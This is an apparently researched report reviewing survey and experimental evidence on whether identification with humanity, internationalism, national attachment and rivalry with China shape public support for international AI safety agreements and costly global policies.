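When Fabre divided the explained variation among all the predictors, this question accounted for the largest share in both cases, ahead of vote and country. This is the best evidence so far that people with wide loyalties tend to support costly international policies. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so the group someone defends is a poor guide to what that person will support.

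Another difference from the IWAH is that the question asks about voting. This makes it nearly a question about political opinion, which probably makes the link look stronger. People also answered it after dozens of questions about helping poor countries, so they may again have wanted to sound consistent.

Support was lower for policies with an obvious personal cost. Among Fabre's respondents who weren't indifferent, 81% accepted a minimum tax on billionaires, but only 53% accepted a levy that would raise the price of flights by 30%. When respondents were asked whether their own taxes should go toward solving global problems, 41% agreed and 28% disagreed.

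An earlier survey by Fabre and colleagues of 40,680 people in 20 countries found a similar pattern. In rich countries, support for a global carbon tax with stated costs was 28 percentage points lower than support for a global emissions limit with no stated costs, though some people may prefer limits to taxes. A poll about an AI treaty could therefore greatly overstate support if it leaves out the treaty's costs.

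People also attach conditions to helping. In the US and the four European countries, 62% wanted more foreign aid, but only 17% wanted it unconditionally. Of those who set conditions, 73% wanted to be sure that the money reached people in need, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too.

Full participation seems to matter less. In Fabre's survey, acceptance of an international version of the climate scheme fell only from 68% to 65% when the participating countries produced 33% of world emissions instead of 72%. This may not carry over to AI. A country that stays out of either kind of agreement makes it less effective, but staying out of an AI agreement might also give that country a technological lead over the countries that joined.

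Even sincere support may have little political effect. When Fabre asked people at the start of the survey what worried them or what the public debate neglected, they talked about the cost of living and hardly ever about global inequality. Adding a global tax on millionaires to a political program made people only 4 percentage points more likely to choose it.

The survey in 20 countries also asked about a world assembly on climate change. According to CNRS News, the question described a democratic body that would draft international treaties, with one vote for every adult in the world. A majority supported it in every country except the US, where 48% did. The assembly would only draft treaties, so the answers don't show whether people would let an international body enforce rules on their own country. The published results also don't show whether support was higher among people who identify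 more with humanity.

### Rival explanations

Identification with humanity might predict all these views only because it correlates with empathy, universalist values (roughly, a belief in equal concern for everyone), left-wing politics, education or trust in other people. None of the three studies with the most useful models controlled for all five.

| Study | Empathy | Universalist values | Left–right politics | Education | General trust |
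|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barragan and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bassett and Cleveland | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fabre | No | No | Yes, through vote | Yes | No |

Education is the least likely factor to explain much of the link. In Fabre's model, it accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in support for the climate scheme and 1.2% for the ten policies.

Political views matter more. On the left, 59% of people said they defend humans or sentient beings, compared with 32% on the center-right and far right. The group people defend still improved predictions after Fabre accounted for vote, as did the IWAH after Bassett and Cleveland accounted for conservatism. Politics is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although both studies measured it crudely, Fabre with a few broad categories of vote and Bassett and Cleveland with a single question.

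If a study measures other traits crudely, identification with humanity can appear to explain support that those traits cause. In an invented example, empathy alone causes both identification and support for a policy, and correlates at .5 with each. A questionnaire measures empathy imperfectly, with scores that correlate at .8 with people's true empathy. Those scores would explain 16% of the variation in support. Adding identification would raise this to about 17%, even though identification has no effect of its own. In a survey of several thousand people, that extra percentage point would be highly statistically significant.

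The 4 or 5 points in Fabre's survey and the 8 points for refugees are larger than this, but neither study measured empathy. McFarland and colleagues measured it, and the IWAH still predicted humanitarian concern after accounting for empathy. It is unknown whether the IWAH would still predict support for a costly treaty.

Universalist values are hard to separate from identification with humanity. Fabre treats the question about which group people defend as a measure of universalism, so it can't also test whether identification matters beyond universalism. A second measure, also called universalism but based on the moral words people used in their written answers, correlated at only .03 with the first.

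General trust may be the most important gap for AI. A person can help a stranger without trusting anyone, but a treaty works only if other countries keep to it. In the six-country public-goods game, higher expectations of others accounted for about 40% of the link between identification and giving. Fabre and colleagues found that trust in one's own government was among the strongest correlates of support for the climate scheme. Trusting one's government is different from trusting people in general, but an AI agreement would probably need some of both.

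Controlling for too many variables can also be misleading. Among 239 students and staff at a university in Hong Kong, people who identified more with humanity were more likely to turn off their lights for Earth Hour, an annual environmental event. This link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for people's attitudes and sense of moral obligation, but identification still predicted the behavior indirectly through both. If identifying with humanity makes people feel obliged to act, controlling for that obligation will hide a real effect.

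Pong and Tam found that obligation and a sense of responsibility were the most common links between identification with humanity and people's responses to climate change. Identification with humanity may similarly increase support for AI safety cooperation by making people feel that their country has a duty not to endanger others.

### Politicians and international law

In *Due Deference*, Bayram (2017) surveyed German politicians, who, unlike most citizens, may have to decide whether their country keeps its promises to other countries. The study included two experiments on complying with international law. Politicians with a strong cosmopolitan identity, meaning they saw themselves as part of a world community, felt obliged to follow international law, and this made them favor compliance for more than selfish reasons. Those with a weak cosmopolitan identity did not feel the same respect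 for it. The second experiment, whose participants were chosen because they were easy to recruit, gave similar results.

This matters for the payoff example in the first section, where a selfish country should sign a treaty only if the chance that the other side will cheat is below 50%. That chance is lower if the other side's leaders feel bound by international law. Their identification with the world could therefore make an agreement possible even with a selfish partner, if the partner can tell how they feel.

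The politicians' identities were not randomly assigned, so legal training or party loyalty might explain part of the result. Respect for international law is also relatively easy to find in Germany, while the most important AI agreements would depend on politicians in Washington and Beijing. Respect for existing law may not extend to signing new treaties, and politicians who take such commitments seriously might even be more careful about making them.

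### How strong is the evidence for each outcome?

The table is roughly ordered, starting with attitudes that require no sacrifice and ending with support for policies that would cost people money or limit their country's freedom to act.

| Outcome | Best evidence that identification with humanity predicts it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change | Many studies, some covering dozens of countries | Strong that a link exists, weak on its size |
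| Private environmental behavior | Many studies, mostly of what people say they do; the link often weakens after adjustment | Moderate |
| Following health advice and helping the sick | 2,537 volunteers, mostly describing intentions; small effects | Moderate |
| Climate and food-waste policies | Five studies of 258 to 508 people, all positive | Moderate |
| Aid and asylum for refugees | Two small US samples; 8 extra points of explained variation in the first | Moderate |
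| Costly global climate and aid policies | 12,001 people in eleven countries; 4 to 5 extra points, but from a question about voting | Moderate for wide loyalties, untested with the IWAH |
| Politicians' compliance with international law | German politicians, plus a second experiment | Limited |
| Giving an international body authority over one's own country | No direct test in these studies | None |

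## Do they support international AI rules more than others do?

Perhaps, but searches of research databases and the wider web found no study that reports whether people who identify more with humanity are more supportive of international cooperation on AI safety. The searches weren't exhaustive and may have missed a small or very recent study.

Several studies measure identification with humanity or world citizenship, but not views on international AI rules. Wang and Peng measured identification with humanity and experience with AI. Global Nation covers world citizenship and enforcement by international institutions, but on issues like the environment. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* links the IWAH to outcomes ranging from donating blood to forgiving former national enemies.

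Lundgren and Tallberg came closest to testing this. Their seven-country survey asked people whether they saw themselves more as citizens of their own country or of the world, but their paper reports no results for that question. It compares people by internationalism instead, which is different from seeing oneself as a citizen of the world.

### What people in seven countries chose

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed each of their 14,239 respondents nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Every proposal had three features, each with two versions:

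- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally, with each country setting its own, or internationally, by agreement among many countries.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The features varied at random, so international and national proposals were otherwise much alike, and any difference in how often people chose them comes from the word "international".

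Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Government authority and international rules each raised it by only 2.9. These figures slightly understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same version of a given feature, and neither could win on it. In the other 57%, the results imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, the government one 53% and the international one 53%. (Each share is 50% plus the effect divided by twice 0.57.)

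The table makes the same conversion for each country. "n.s." marks shares that are not clearly different from 50%.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 62% | 47% (n.s.) | 56% |
| India | 53% (n.s.) | 51% (n.s.) | 55% |
| Brazil | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| United Kingdom | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| United States | 65% | 52% | 50% (n.s.) |
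| China | 51% (n.s.) | 59% | 46% |

The public in five of the seven countries prefers international rules. The exceptions are the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI safety agreement. Americans have no clear preference, and Chinese respondents prefer national rules.

None of these preferences about level is strong. On the seven-point scale, people rated international proposals only 0.06 points higher than national ones, and they rated even the less popular versions above the midpoint. Most people would apparently accept either. The preference for international rules was 2.8 percentage points stronger in the third set of questions than in the first, whichever topic came third. That difference is almost as large as the average effect, so some people may have been forming their views as they answered.

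Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, so the Chinese result doesn't reflect opposition to it. They also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales. Making people choose between two proposals removes that problem, and in those choices Chinese respondents favored national rules written by governments.

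For Americans, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a strong preference either way, since the true share choosing international rules is probably between 49% and 51.5%. But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 US poll on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Americans preferred international coordination on AGI to full US control of its own AI trajectory by 49% to 41%. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Americans put international scientific organizations among their top choices to decide how superhuman AI develops. Perhaps Americans see more need for other countries' help with AGI than with AI in offices and police stations.

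Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that China and the US are less willing to embrace international rules because they dominate AI. That is plausible, since a country that leads in AI gives up more by accepting common limits.

Identification with humanity also fits part of the pattern across countries. India and South Africa, which have the strongest preferences for international rules here, were among the three countries where students identified most with humanity in the 45-country study by Hamer and colleagues. If the seven countries' preferences were ranked at random, those two would take the top two places about 5% of the time. But the gaps in preference between the top five could be due to chance, and Chinese students were not among the lowest scorers on identification. The seven countries also differ in many other ways, so the match is weak evidence.

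### Internationalism is not identification with humanity

Respondents answered the internationalism question before the experiment. Those who agreed that their country should cooperate even at some cost to its sovereignty had a sizable preference for international AI rules. Among those who disagreed, the preference was essentially absent. (The paper plots this comparison without printing the percentages, and leaves out people who chose the middle answer.)

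People who reject shared sovereignty didn't prefer national rules, which is a little surprising. They may not have seen "international level" as a threat to sovereignty, because no proposal mentioned inspectors, penalties or anything their country would have to give up.

The result is useful, but internationalists don't necessarily identify with humanity. A factory owner in Munich who cares little about strangers may want international AI rules so that his foreign competitors face the same costs as he does. A nurse in Cape Town may care deeply about people everywhere and still distrust international bodies because dictatorships have a vote in them. On the internationalism question, the factory owner would favor cooperation and the nurse would oppose it, but the nurse would score higher on the IWAH.

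The question also partly restates the outcome. Someone who agrees that countries should solve global problems together, at some cost in sovereignty, has more or less said that she favors international rules, so when she picks them for AI she is applying a general opinion to a particular case. The IWAH's concern items overlap with helping refugees in the same way, but the overlap is worse here because both questions are about how governments should make policy.

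The experiment randomized the features people saw, but not whether they were internationalists. It therefore shows that the word "international" changed what internationalists chose, but not that becoming an internationalist would change anyone's choices. Education, travel or trust could influence both internationalism and these choices.

Identifying with humanity might affect people's views on AI by making them more internationalist. If so, the experiment tested the second step, from internationalism to views on AI, and nobody has tested the first step for AI. The overall correlation could be much smaller than the correlation at either step. Internationalism correlated at .23 with agreement that AI requires regulation. If identification with humanity correlates at .4 with internationalism, which is only a guess, and affects views on AI in no other way, then it would correlate at roughly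 .09 (.4 × .23) with support for regulation.

Even the .23 may be too high. The two questions came one after the other and used the same agree-disagree scale, so people who tend to agree with statements would have scored high on both. But that correlation is with support for AI regulation of any kind, and internationalism might correlate more strongly with support for a treaty.

The same survey's unreported question about world citizenship could provide a first direct test at almost no cost. Researchers would compare how much the word "international" raises support for a proposal among people who feel more like world citizens and among those who feel more like citizens of their country. If respondents divided evenly between the two groups, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about 2.4 percentage points, such as an effect of 4.1 points among world citizens and 1.7 among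 the rest.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how much people trust others in general. None of the three studies with the most useful models of refugee, health and climate attitudes controlled for this, so the analysis could check whether world citizenship predicts anything beyond trust, education and ideology. It should report results with and without internationalism as a control.

This test would understate how many people care about both the world and their country, as questions that set one against the other usually do. Another weakness, shared with the published results, is that the proposals concern work, policing and warfare. None of them covers AI systems that escape human control or dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models.

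It's hard to say which way that matters. People chose the international proposal 54% of the time for warfare, compared with 52% for the workplace and 51% for policing. A country can protect its own office workers alone, but it can't stop another country's drones alone. If people prefer international rules more when the harm crosses borders, their preference might be even stronger for an AI disaster. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans again had no clear preference. People in those two countries may think of the most advanced AI as they think of weapons, and prefer not to let others regulate it.

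### Fear, knowledge, politics and trust

People who see AI as a risk want more regulation, but they don't favor international rules much more than others do. The table compares the predictors of support for regulation in general with the predictors of a preference for international rules. The figures for risk, education and income come from a model that accounts for several other characteristics.

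| Characteristic | Support for regulating AI at all (1–7) | Preference for international over national rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as a risk, not an opportunity | 0.63 points higher | Little different |
| Internationalism | Correlation of .23 | Clearly stronger |
| Left or right | No clear difference | Little different |
| Confidence in the United Nations | Not in the model | Slightly stronger |
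| High education and income | Each more than 0.6 points higher | No clear difference for people with both and a professional job |

Perceived risk mainly affected how people chose between safety and innovation. This weakens the hope that people will want international cooperation once they take the dangers of AI seriously. Someone who fears AI may be content with strict rules from their own government. To want a treaty, they would also have to believe that national rules can't protect them from AI built in other countries. The survey did not measure that belief, which may matter more than either fear or identification with humanity.

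Worry about AI and internationalism correlated at −.09, so the people most worried about AI may be slightly less internationalist. But the correlation is tiny and pools seven countries with very different averages, so it may not reflect how the two attitudes are related among individuals within any of them. It provides no evidence that people who fear AI more are also more supportive of international cooperation.

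The pattern for knowledge is similar. About 23% of respondents correctly answered all three factual questions, one of which was to pick the AI company from a list that included a shipping line and an insurer. Those who got all three right were 0.26 points more supportive of regulation than the others and had a stronger preference for government over industry, but their preference for safety was about the same.

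The results on ideology can seem inconsistent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right views made little difference to any of the three choices, but Fathom found that Republicans were the only group of Americans who preferred national control to international coordination on AGI.

Both results can be right because they rest on different measures. The seven-country survey classified people by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's duty to provide for people. These are economic questions, and someone who wants lower taxes can still support treaties. Being a Republican in 2026 is also related to how a person sees other countries and American power. The null result therefore doesn't show that an AI treaty would avoid partisan division in the US.

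Research on jobs suggests that the parties may be diverging on AI more generally. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran an experiment with 6,000 people in the US and Canada. Respondents judged scenarios in which companies either adopted generative AI or moved work abroad, with varying effects on jobs and prices. They were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. They also viewed AI more favorably than offshoring, and this preference was stronger among Democrats.

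That preference is interesting because workers lose their jobs whether the work goes to software or overseas. Someone who counted everyone's welfare equally might even prefer offshoring, since a worker abroad gains the job. So part of the difference could come from favoring one's own country. But people may instead expect new technology to bring benefits, which is how the researchers explain why support for AI falls when it costs jobs. The experiment would be more relevant here if it had measured identification with humanity and checked whether the gap was smaller among people who scored high.

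According to *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), the same research team divides people into "substituters," who expect AI to replace workers and lower wages, and "complementers," who expect it to make workers more productive. Substituters are the somewhat larger group and lean Republican in the US. They are also more likely to favor restricting immigration and taxing companies that replace people with robots, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*.

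People can therefore both worry about AI and want tighter borders. This fits the experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which threatening news about robots made people less willing to help outsiders. A campaign that relied on fear of job losses could win support for strict AI rules from people who have no interest in making those rules with other countries.

These divisions may not last. Magistro told Northeastern University that attitudes to AI could still change easily. Regulatory oversight was the second most popular response to job losses in both countries, with support across the political spectrum. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related study of the same two countries, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divides. The study also included a warning that politicians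 could easily exploit them.

People with more confidence in their national government had a stronger preference for government-written rules, but they did not support regulation more. Internationalism was unrelated to trust in government, with a correlation of .01, so people who want international rules do not seem to want them because they trust or distrust their own leaders. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, finds general support for international AI governance but only low to middling confidence that governments or technology companies will manage AI well. However, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) finds that supporters of international cooperation in the US and China are more trusting of many other actors, including rivals.

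### What kind of agreement do people prefer?

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a slide presentation of early results, asked about international agreements in more detail than Lundgren and Tallberg did. In June to August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China, and asked them to choose between pairs of international AI agreements. The agreements varied at random in four ways:

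- between 40 and 160 of the world's 195 countries would take part
- the UN, the EU, the US, China, or India and Brazil together would lead in writing the agreement
- there would be no enforcement, or enforcement by each country, by several countries or globally
- the agreement would cover one problem, such as autonomous weapons or misinformation, or AI risks in general

Broad participation had the strongest effect on people's choices. People also strongly supported some forms of enforcement, and those in every country preferred the UN to lead.

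In Fabre's survey on climate policy, by contrast, broader participation made little difference to acceptance. The two designs differ too much to compare closely, because a feature can determine which of two agreements people choose without determining whether they would accept either.

The support for enforcement is encouraging for anyone who wants more than an incident channel. A binding agreement might also appeal to people who care little about foreigners, as in the imagined vote on the public-goods game. But respondents weren't asked to imagine their own country being inspected. They also chose only between international agreements, so their choices alone can't show who would prefer no agreement.

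Respondents also separately rated their support for each of the six proposed agreements they saw. Gallego and colleagues compared the number that nationalists would support with the number that non-nationalists would support. In their summary, they report higher support among young and highly educated people but draw no conclusion about nationalists. Even a clear difference would have been indirect evidence, because a person who isn't a nationalist may not feel attached to humanity or any other large group.

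General AI risk was only one of six possible subjects for the agreements in the experiment. Respondents most often named weapons and job losses as their main concerns, but agreements on data privacy got the most support. Gallego and colleagues wonder whether people think rules work better for privacy than for weapons. If so, a campaign for AI safety cooperation would need to convince people both that the danger is real and that an agreement can work.

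### How much could a campaign change?

In the absence of a direct test, a worked example can at least show what size of effect would be realistic. Suppose an organization runs a campaign to strengthen identification with humanity, hoping to raise support for an AI safety agreement. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- At the start, 60% of people support the agreement.
- Raising identification by one standard deviation raises support by 0.2 standard deviations.
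- The campaign raises average identification by 0.2 standard deviations, and the rise lasts.

Support then rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. To convert this into percentage points, we can assume that strength of support follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point says yes. If 60% of people say yes before the campaign, that point is 0.253 standard deviations below the average. The campaign shifts the whole curve up by 0.04, so the point is now 0.293 below the average and 61.5% of people say yes, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points.

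The assumptions are guesses, but they have some support in the study by Sparkman and colleagues. The assumed link of 0.2 is close to the study's correlation of 0.17 between belonging and health intentions. The campaign's assumed effect is close to the 0.24 by which the study's writing task raised belonging, though that rise may have been short-lived.

| Scenario | Effect of identification on support | Rise in identification | Change in support |
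|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.5 points |
| Identification works only through internationalism | 0.09 | 0.2 | +0.7 points |
| Three in ten people see the campaign, and half its effect fades | 0.2 | 0.03 | +0.2 points |
| Strong link and a very effective campaign | 0.4 | 0.45 | +6.8 points |

The last row combines two of the largest figures from earlier sections: the correlation of .39 with support for refugees, and the rise in closeness to humanity after people read about a future full of robots. Both probably overstate what a campaign could do, since other traits may explain part of the correlation, and the text about robots was leading.

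The effect could also be larger than the main estimate if the people the campaign persuaded then persuaded others, or if it convinced people that AI dangers cross borders. It would be smaller if nearly everyone already agreed, and starting from 90% support, the same campaign would add only 0.7 points.

Polls before and after the campaign would each need roughly 16,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 1.5 points, which is more than took part in the whole seven-country survey. An effect of that size could still decide a close referendum, but governments rarely hold referendums on technology treaties.

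If identification correlates at .2 with support, about 68% of people one standard deviation above average in identification would support the agreement, compared with 52% of those one standard deviation below. A campaign could use that 16-point gap to find likely supporters, even though it could do little to create more of them by trying to raise identification.

The terms of an agreement probably affect support more than identification with humanity does. In the same Fathom poll of 2,036 Americans, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to cede control (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026). On the assumptions above, identification with humanity would have to rise by about 1.7 standard deviations to offset that drop, more than eight times the rise in the main estimate.

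Arguments about cost can reduce support for domestic rules too. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo used 2024 survey data from the same six countries to test arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation. All three kinds of argument could change people's views, but in most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support the most. Opponents of an AI agreement would therefore have an easier task than campaigners trying to make people feel closer to humanity.

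## Does national attachment or fear of a rival reduce support for cooperation?

Attachment to one's country probably does little to reduce support for international cooperation, and sometimes seems to increase it. Distrust of a particular rival looks like a bigger obstacle, at least to an AI agreement that includes both the United States and China. But none of the main surveys on AI measured identification with humanity, national attachment and distrust of a rival together, so any comparison of their effects is indirect.

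### Loving a country and wanting it to win

National attachment means feeling close to one's country, while nationalism is the belief that one's country is superior and should do better than others. A Canadian who would be homesick anywhere else is attached to Canada, but she isn't a nationalist unless she also wants Canada to outdo other countries. A nationalist may object to an AI treaty simply because it leaves a rival just as well off, while someone who is only attached to her country would not object for that reason.

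Questions that make people choose between world and nation can't show this difference. The world-citizen question in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey uses a seven-point scale from national citizenship to world citizenship. The table shows how four invented people might answer it.

| | Attachment to country | Identification with humanity | Nationalism | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Strong | Strong | Weak | Middle |
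| Tom | Weak | Weak | Weak | Middle |
| Carla | Strong | Weak | Weak | More a citizen of her country |
| Viktor | Strong | Weak | Strong | More a citizen of his country |

Leila and Tom give the same answer, but she might accept a sacrifice for people abroad and he might not. Carla and Viktor also give matching answers, but she might welcome a treaty that makes her country safer, while he might reject it because it makes a rival safer too. People like Leila are not unusual. In the six-country public-goods game, people who identified more with their country usually also identified more with the world.

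Another weakness is that respondents answered the question after judging the AI proposals, so thinking about international rules may have slightly changed how they saw themselves.

### When national identity helped against a global threat

People who identified more with their nation were somewhat more willing to follow health advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic*, Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues (2022) analyzed answers from 49,968 people in 67 countries for a project begun in April 2020. They measured national identification, which is close to national attachment, separately from national narcissism, the belief that one's nation is exceptional but underappreciated by others. National narcissism resembles nationalism, but a person can think their country superior without feeling that others underrate it.

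The table shows how much higher people scored on three outcomes, each measured from 0 to 10, for every extra point of identification or narcissism. Each figure is adjusted for the other predictor and for political ideology.

| Outcome | One more point of national identification | One more point of national narcissism |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance from others | +0.13 | −0.01 |
| Washing hands and other hygiene | +0.13 | +0.06 |
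| Supporting measures such as closing bars | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The links with identification are small. Identification, narcissism and ideology together accounted for only 5% to 8% of the differences between individuals. But the two kinds of national feeling clearly differ. Van Bavel and colleagues cite earlier research that found a sharper contrast: people who identify with their nation tend to be less prejudiced against outgroups, while national narcissists tend to be more prejudiced.

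Because people may exaggerate how well they follow rules, Van Bavel and colleagues also used Google data on how much people moved in 42 countries. Movement fell more in countries where people had reported before the pandemic that they felt prouder of their nation and closer to it, with a correlation of −.40.

Dang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between national identity and public health support*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the original paper may have greatly overestimated these links. They used people's answers to look for hidden subgroups. National identification had a clear positive link with the outcome in only five of the eight subgroups they could analyze, and the largest link was 0.09.

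That part of their criticism is not very convincing, because the method sorted people by the answers that national identification was supposed to predict. Suppose researchers sorted adults by height and then looked for a link between childhood nutrition and height within each group. They would find only a weak one, because everyone in a group would be about equally tall.

Their other objections are stronger. People who feel attached to their nation may be especially eager to look like good citizens in a survey. The correlation with movement also fell to −.29 and was no longer statistically significant after Dang and colleagues accounted for each country's level of development. With only 42 countries, the true figure could be anywhere from about −.55 to zero.

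Van Bavel and colleagues' models also left out identification with humanity. In the pandemic study by Barragan and colleagues, identification with humanity predicted all five health and helping outcomes, and national identification did not. People who feel warmly about their nation often feel warmly about humanity too, so part of the 0.13 may come from identification with humanity.

Even if national identification caused all of the 0.13, the result would apply to only some kinds of AI cooperation. Someone who keeps her distance during an epidemic protects her compatriots first, but people abroad also benefit. Testing AI systems before release works in much the same way, so an American could support it out of concern for Americans. But a patriot might see a slowdown that gives up a lead over China as a loss for her country, unless she thinks the danger from AI is greater than the danger of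 falling behind.

### Helping compatriots more than foreigners

People nearly everywhere are a little more generous to their compatriots. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* describes a December 2018 experiment in which 18,411 people each made twelve decisions, each with a different partner. In every decision, they had 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and could give any number to the partner, who received double. The partner had the same choice. If both people kept everything, they ended up with 10 units each, and if both gave everything, they ended up with 20 each.

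The partner was a compatriot, a person from one of 16 other countries, or a person of unknown nationality. On average, participants gave away 41% of their units. In all 42 nations, they gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, though in three nations the difference could have been due to chance.

The average difference was 0.22 standard deviations. This means that in a random pair of decisions, one about a compatriot and one about someone else, the compatriot would do better about 56% of the time. The difference was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China, but the gap between the two countries is uncertain because each had fewer than 400 participants.

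The results suggested extra generosity toward compatriots more than a wish to treat foreigners badly, which fits attachment better than nationalism. However, participants had no way to harm foreigners in the game, so it could easily have missed hostility. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, which partly explained why they favored them, so some of what looks like national loyalty may be trust.

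Most of the decisions involved imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers used real money for some participants, and this made no clear difference.

The experiment can't show how people treat a rival, because its published average combines friendly and unfriendly countries. Each American made four decisions about foreigners, so there were about 95 American decisions for each of the 16 partner countries, too few to compare countries precisely.

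### Whose idea of humanity?

Even people who identify with humanity may disagree about what humanity is like. *Ingroup Projection as a Challenge of Diversity* (Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens) discusses a theory of how people come to see a large group as resembling their own smaller one. *When does activating diversity alleviate, when does it increase intergroup bias?* gives the example of Germans who think all Europeans should be hardworking. A German who thinks this way may look down on people from another country as bad Europeans, even though she sincerely identifies with Europe.

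The same could happen with humanity and AI. An American might assume that AI "for humanity" must protect free speech, while a Chinese citizen might assume that it must protect social order. Both could score high on the IWAH and still reject the other country's draft treaty, because each would think it departs from what people in general want. In that case, stronger identification with humanity might even make compromise harder.

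The evidence that people project their nation onto humanity is mixed. Earlier studies found that people see their own nation as more typical of humanity than other groups, but *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* did not find this for "humans" or "citizens of the world" in either of two studies. In one study, participants saw migrants as more typical citizens of the world than their compatriots. That is understandable, since migrants have lived in more than one country, but it is weak evidence of how Americans and Chinese people see each other.

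The null results may have occurred because humanity is too vague or too diverse for any nation to claim to represent it. EASP's *The Legacy of European Social Psychology* reports that people who see a larger group as more diverse also view outgroups within it more positively. A campaign for AI cooperation might therefore be more effective if it acknowledged that people want different things from AI instead of insisting that everyone is the same.

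Official language on AI shows why projection might matter but doesn't prove that it occurs. Davutoğlu writes in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* that the US published a policy framework in July 2025 emphasizing national innovation and technological supremacy, and that China published its own global initiative days later. China Daily, a state newspaper, describes China's approach as treating AI as a global public good. Chinese officials may sincerely see their own priorities as humanity's. They may also talk about humanity because it wins support abroad. Davutoğlu interprets both documents as moves in a contest over legitimacy.

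### Arms-race messages in 2018

An early experiment tested whether an appeal to humanity would change what Americans wanted to do about China. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 US adults and told them that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some participants then read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
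- The arms-race article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said whether they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the US had to give up some of its advantages.

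The common-humanity article had no clear effect on support for either policy. This result is unusually relevant because the experiment was about AI, named the rival and mentioned a cost. But a few lines of text may not have made anyone feel closer to humanity. If the four groups were equally large, each had about 500 people, and the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.18 standard deviations or larger. The previous section's main estimate for a whole campaign was much smaller, at 0.04 standard deviations.

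The nationalist article had no clear effect either. The arms-race article slightly reduced support for military investment. The common-humanity article contained the same warning, so the difference between the two articles' effects may come from the choice of speaker or from chance.

On average, Americans weakly agreed with both competing and cooperating with China. Those who wanted to compete were about as likely as anyone else to want to cooperate (the correlation between agreement with the two policies was −.05).

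### What Americans want now

Later surveys have found a similar combination of rivalry and openness. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. On a scale up to 10, 72% rated the importance of US world leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10. The same share, 72%, chose 6 or higher when asked how concerned they would be if China led.

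The survey then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. Among those who chose a substantive option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership. Fewer picked the US government or private firms.

This is weaker support for international cooperation than it may appear. A public-private partnership need not involve any other country, and a multinational partnership could consist of the US and its allies. In addition, the most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, although some people who chose it may have distrusted every option. If three in ten had given this answer, for example, "more than half" of the remaining respondents could be as little as 36% of all respondents.

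Sargent and colleagues used a regression to compare each option with "none of the above". People who valued US leadership more were more likely to choose every other option, including a multinational partnership, perhaps only because they had more definite views about AI. Concern about China did not significantly predict choosing a multinational partnership, but it did predict choosing the US government or private firms.

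These results could make China seem less important than it is. A supporter of AI oversight is more likely to be deciding between shared control and American control than between a multinational partnership and "none of the above", and the published coefficients allow that comparison. The table shows how the odds of choosing one option over another change with each extra point on the rating scale. The odds are the number of people choosing the first option divided by the number choosing the second.

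| One point higher on | Multinational partnership over "none of the above" | US government over "none of the above" | Multinational partnership over US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | ×1.23 | ×1.12 | ×1.10 |
| Importance of US leadership | ×1.18 | ×1.26 | ×0.93 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | ×0.96 (not significant) | ×1.14 | ×0.83 |

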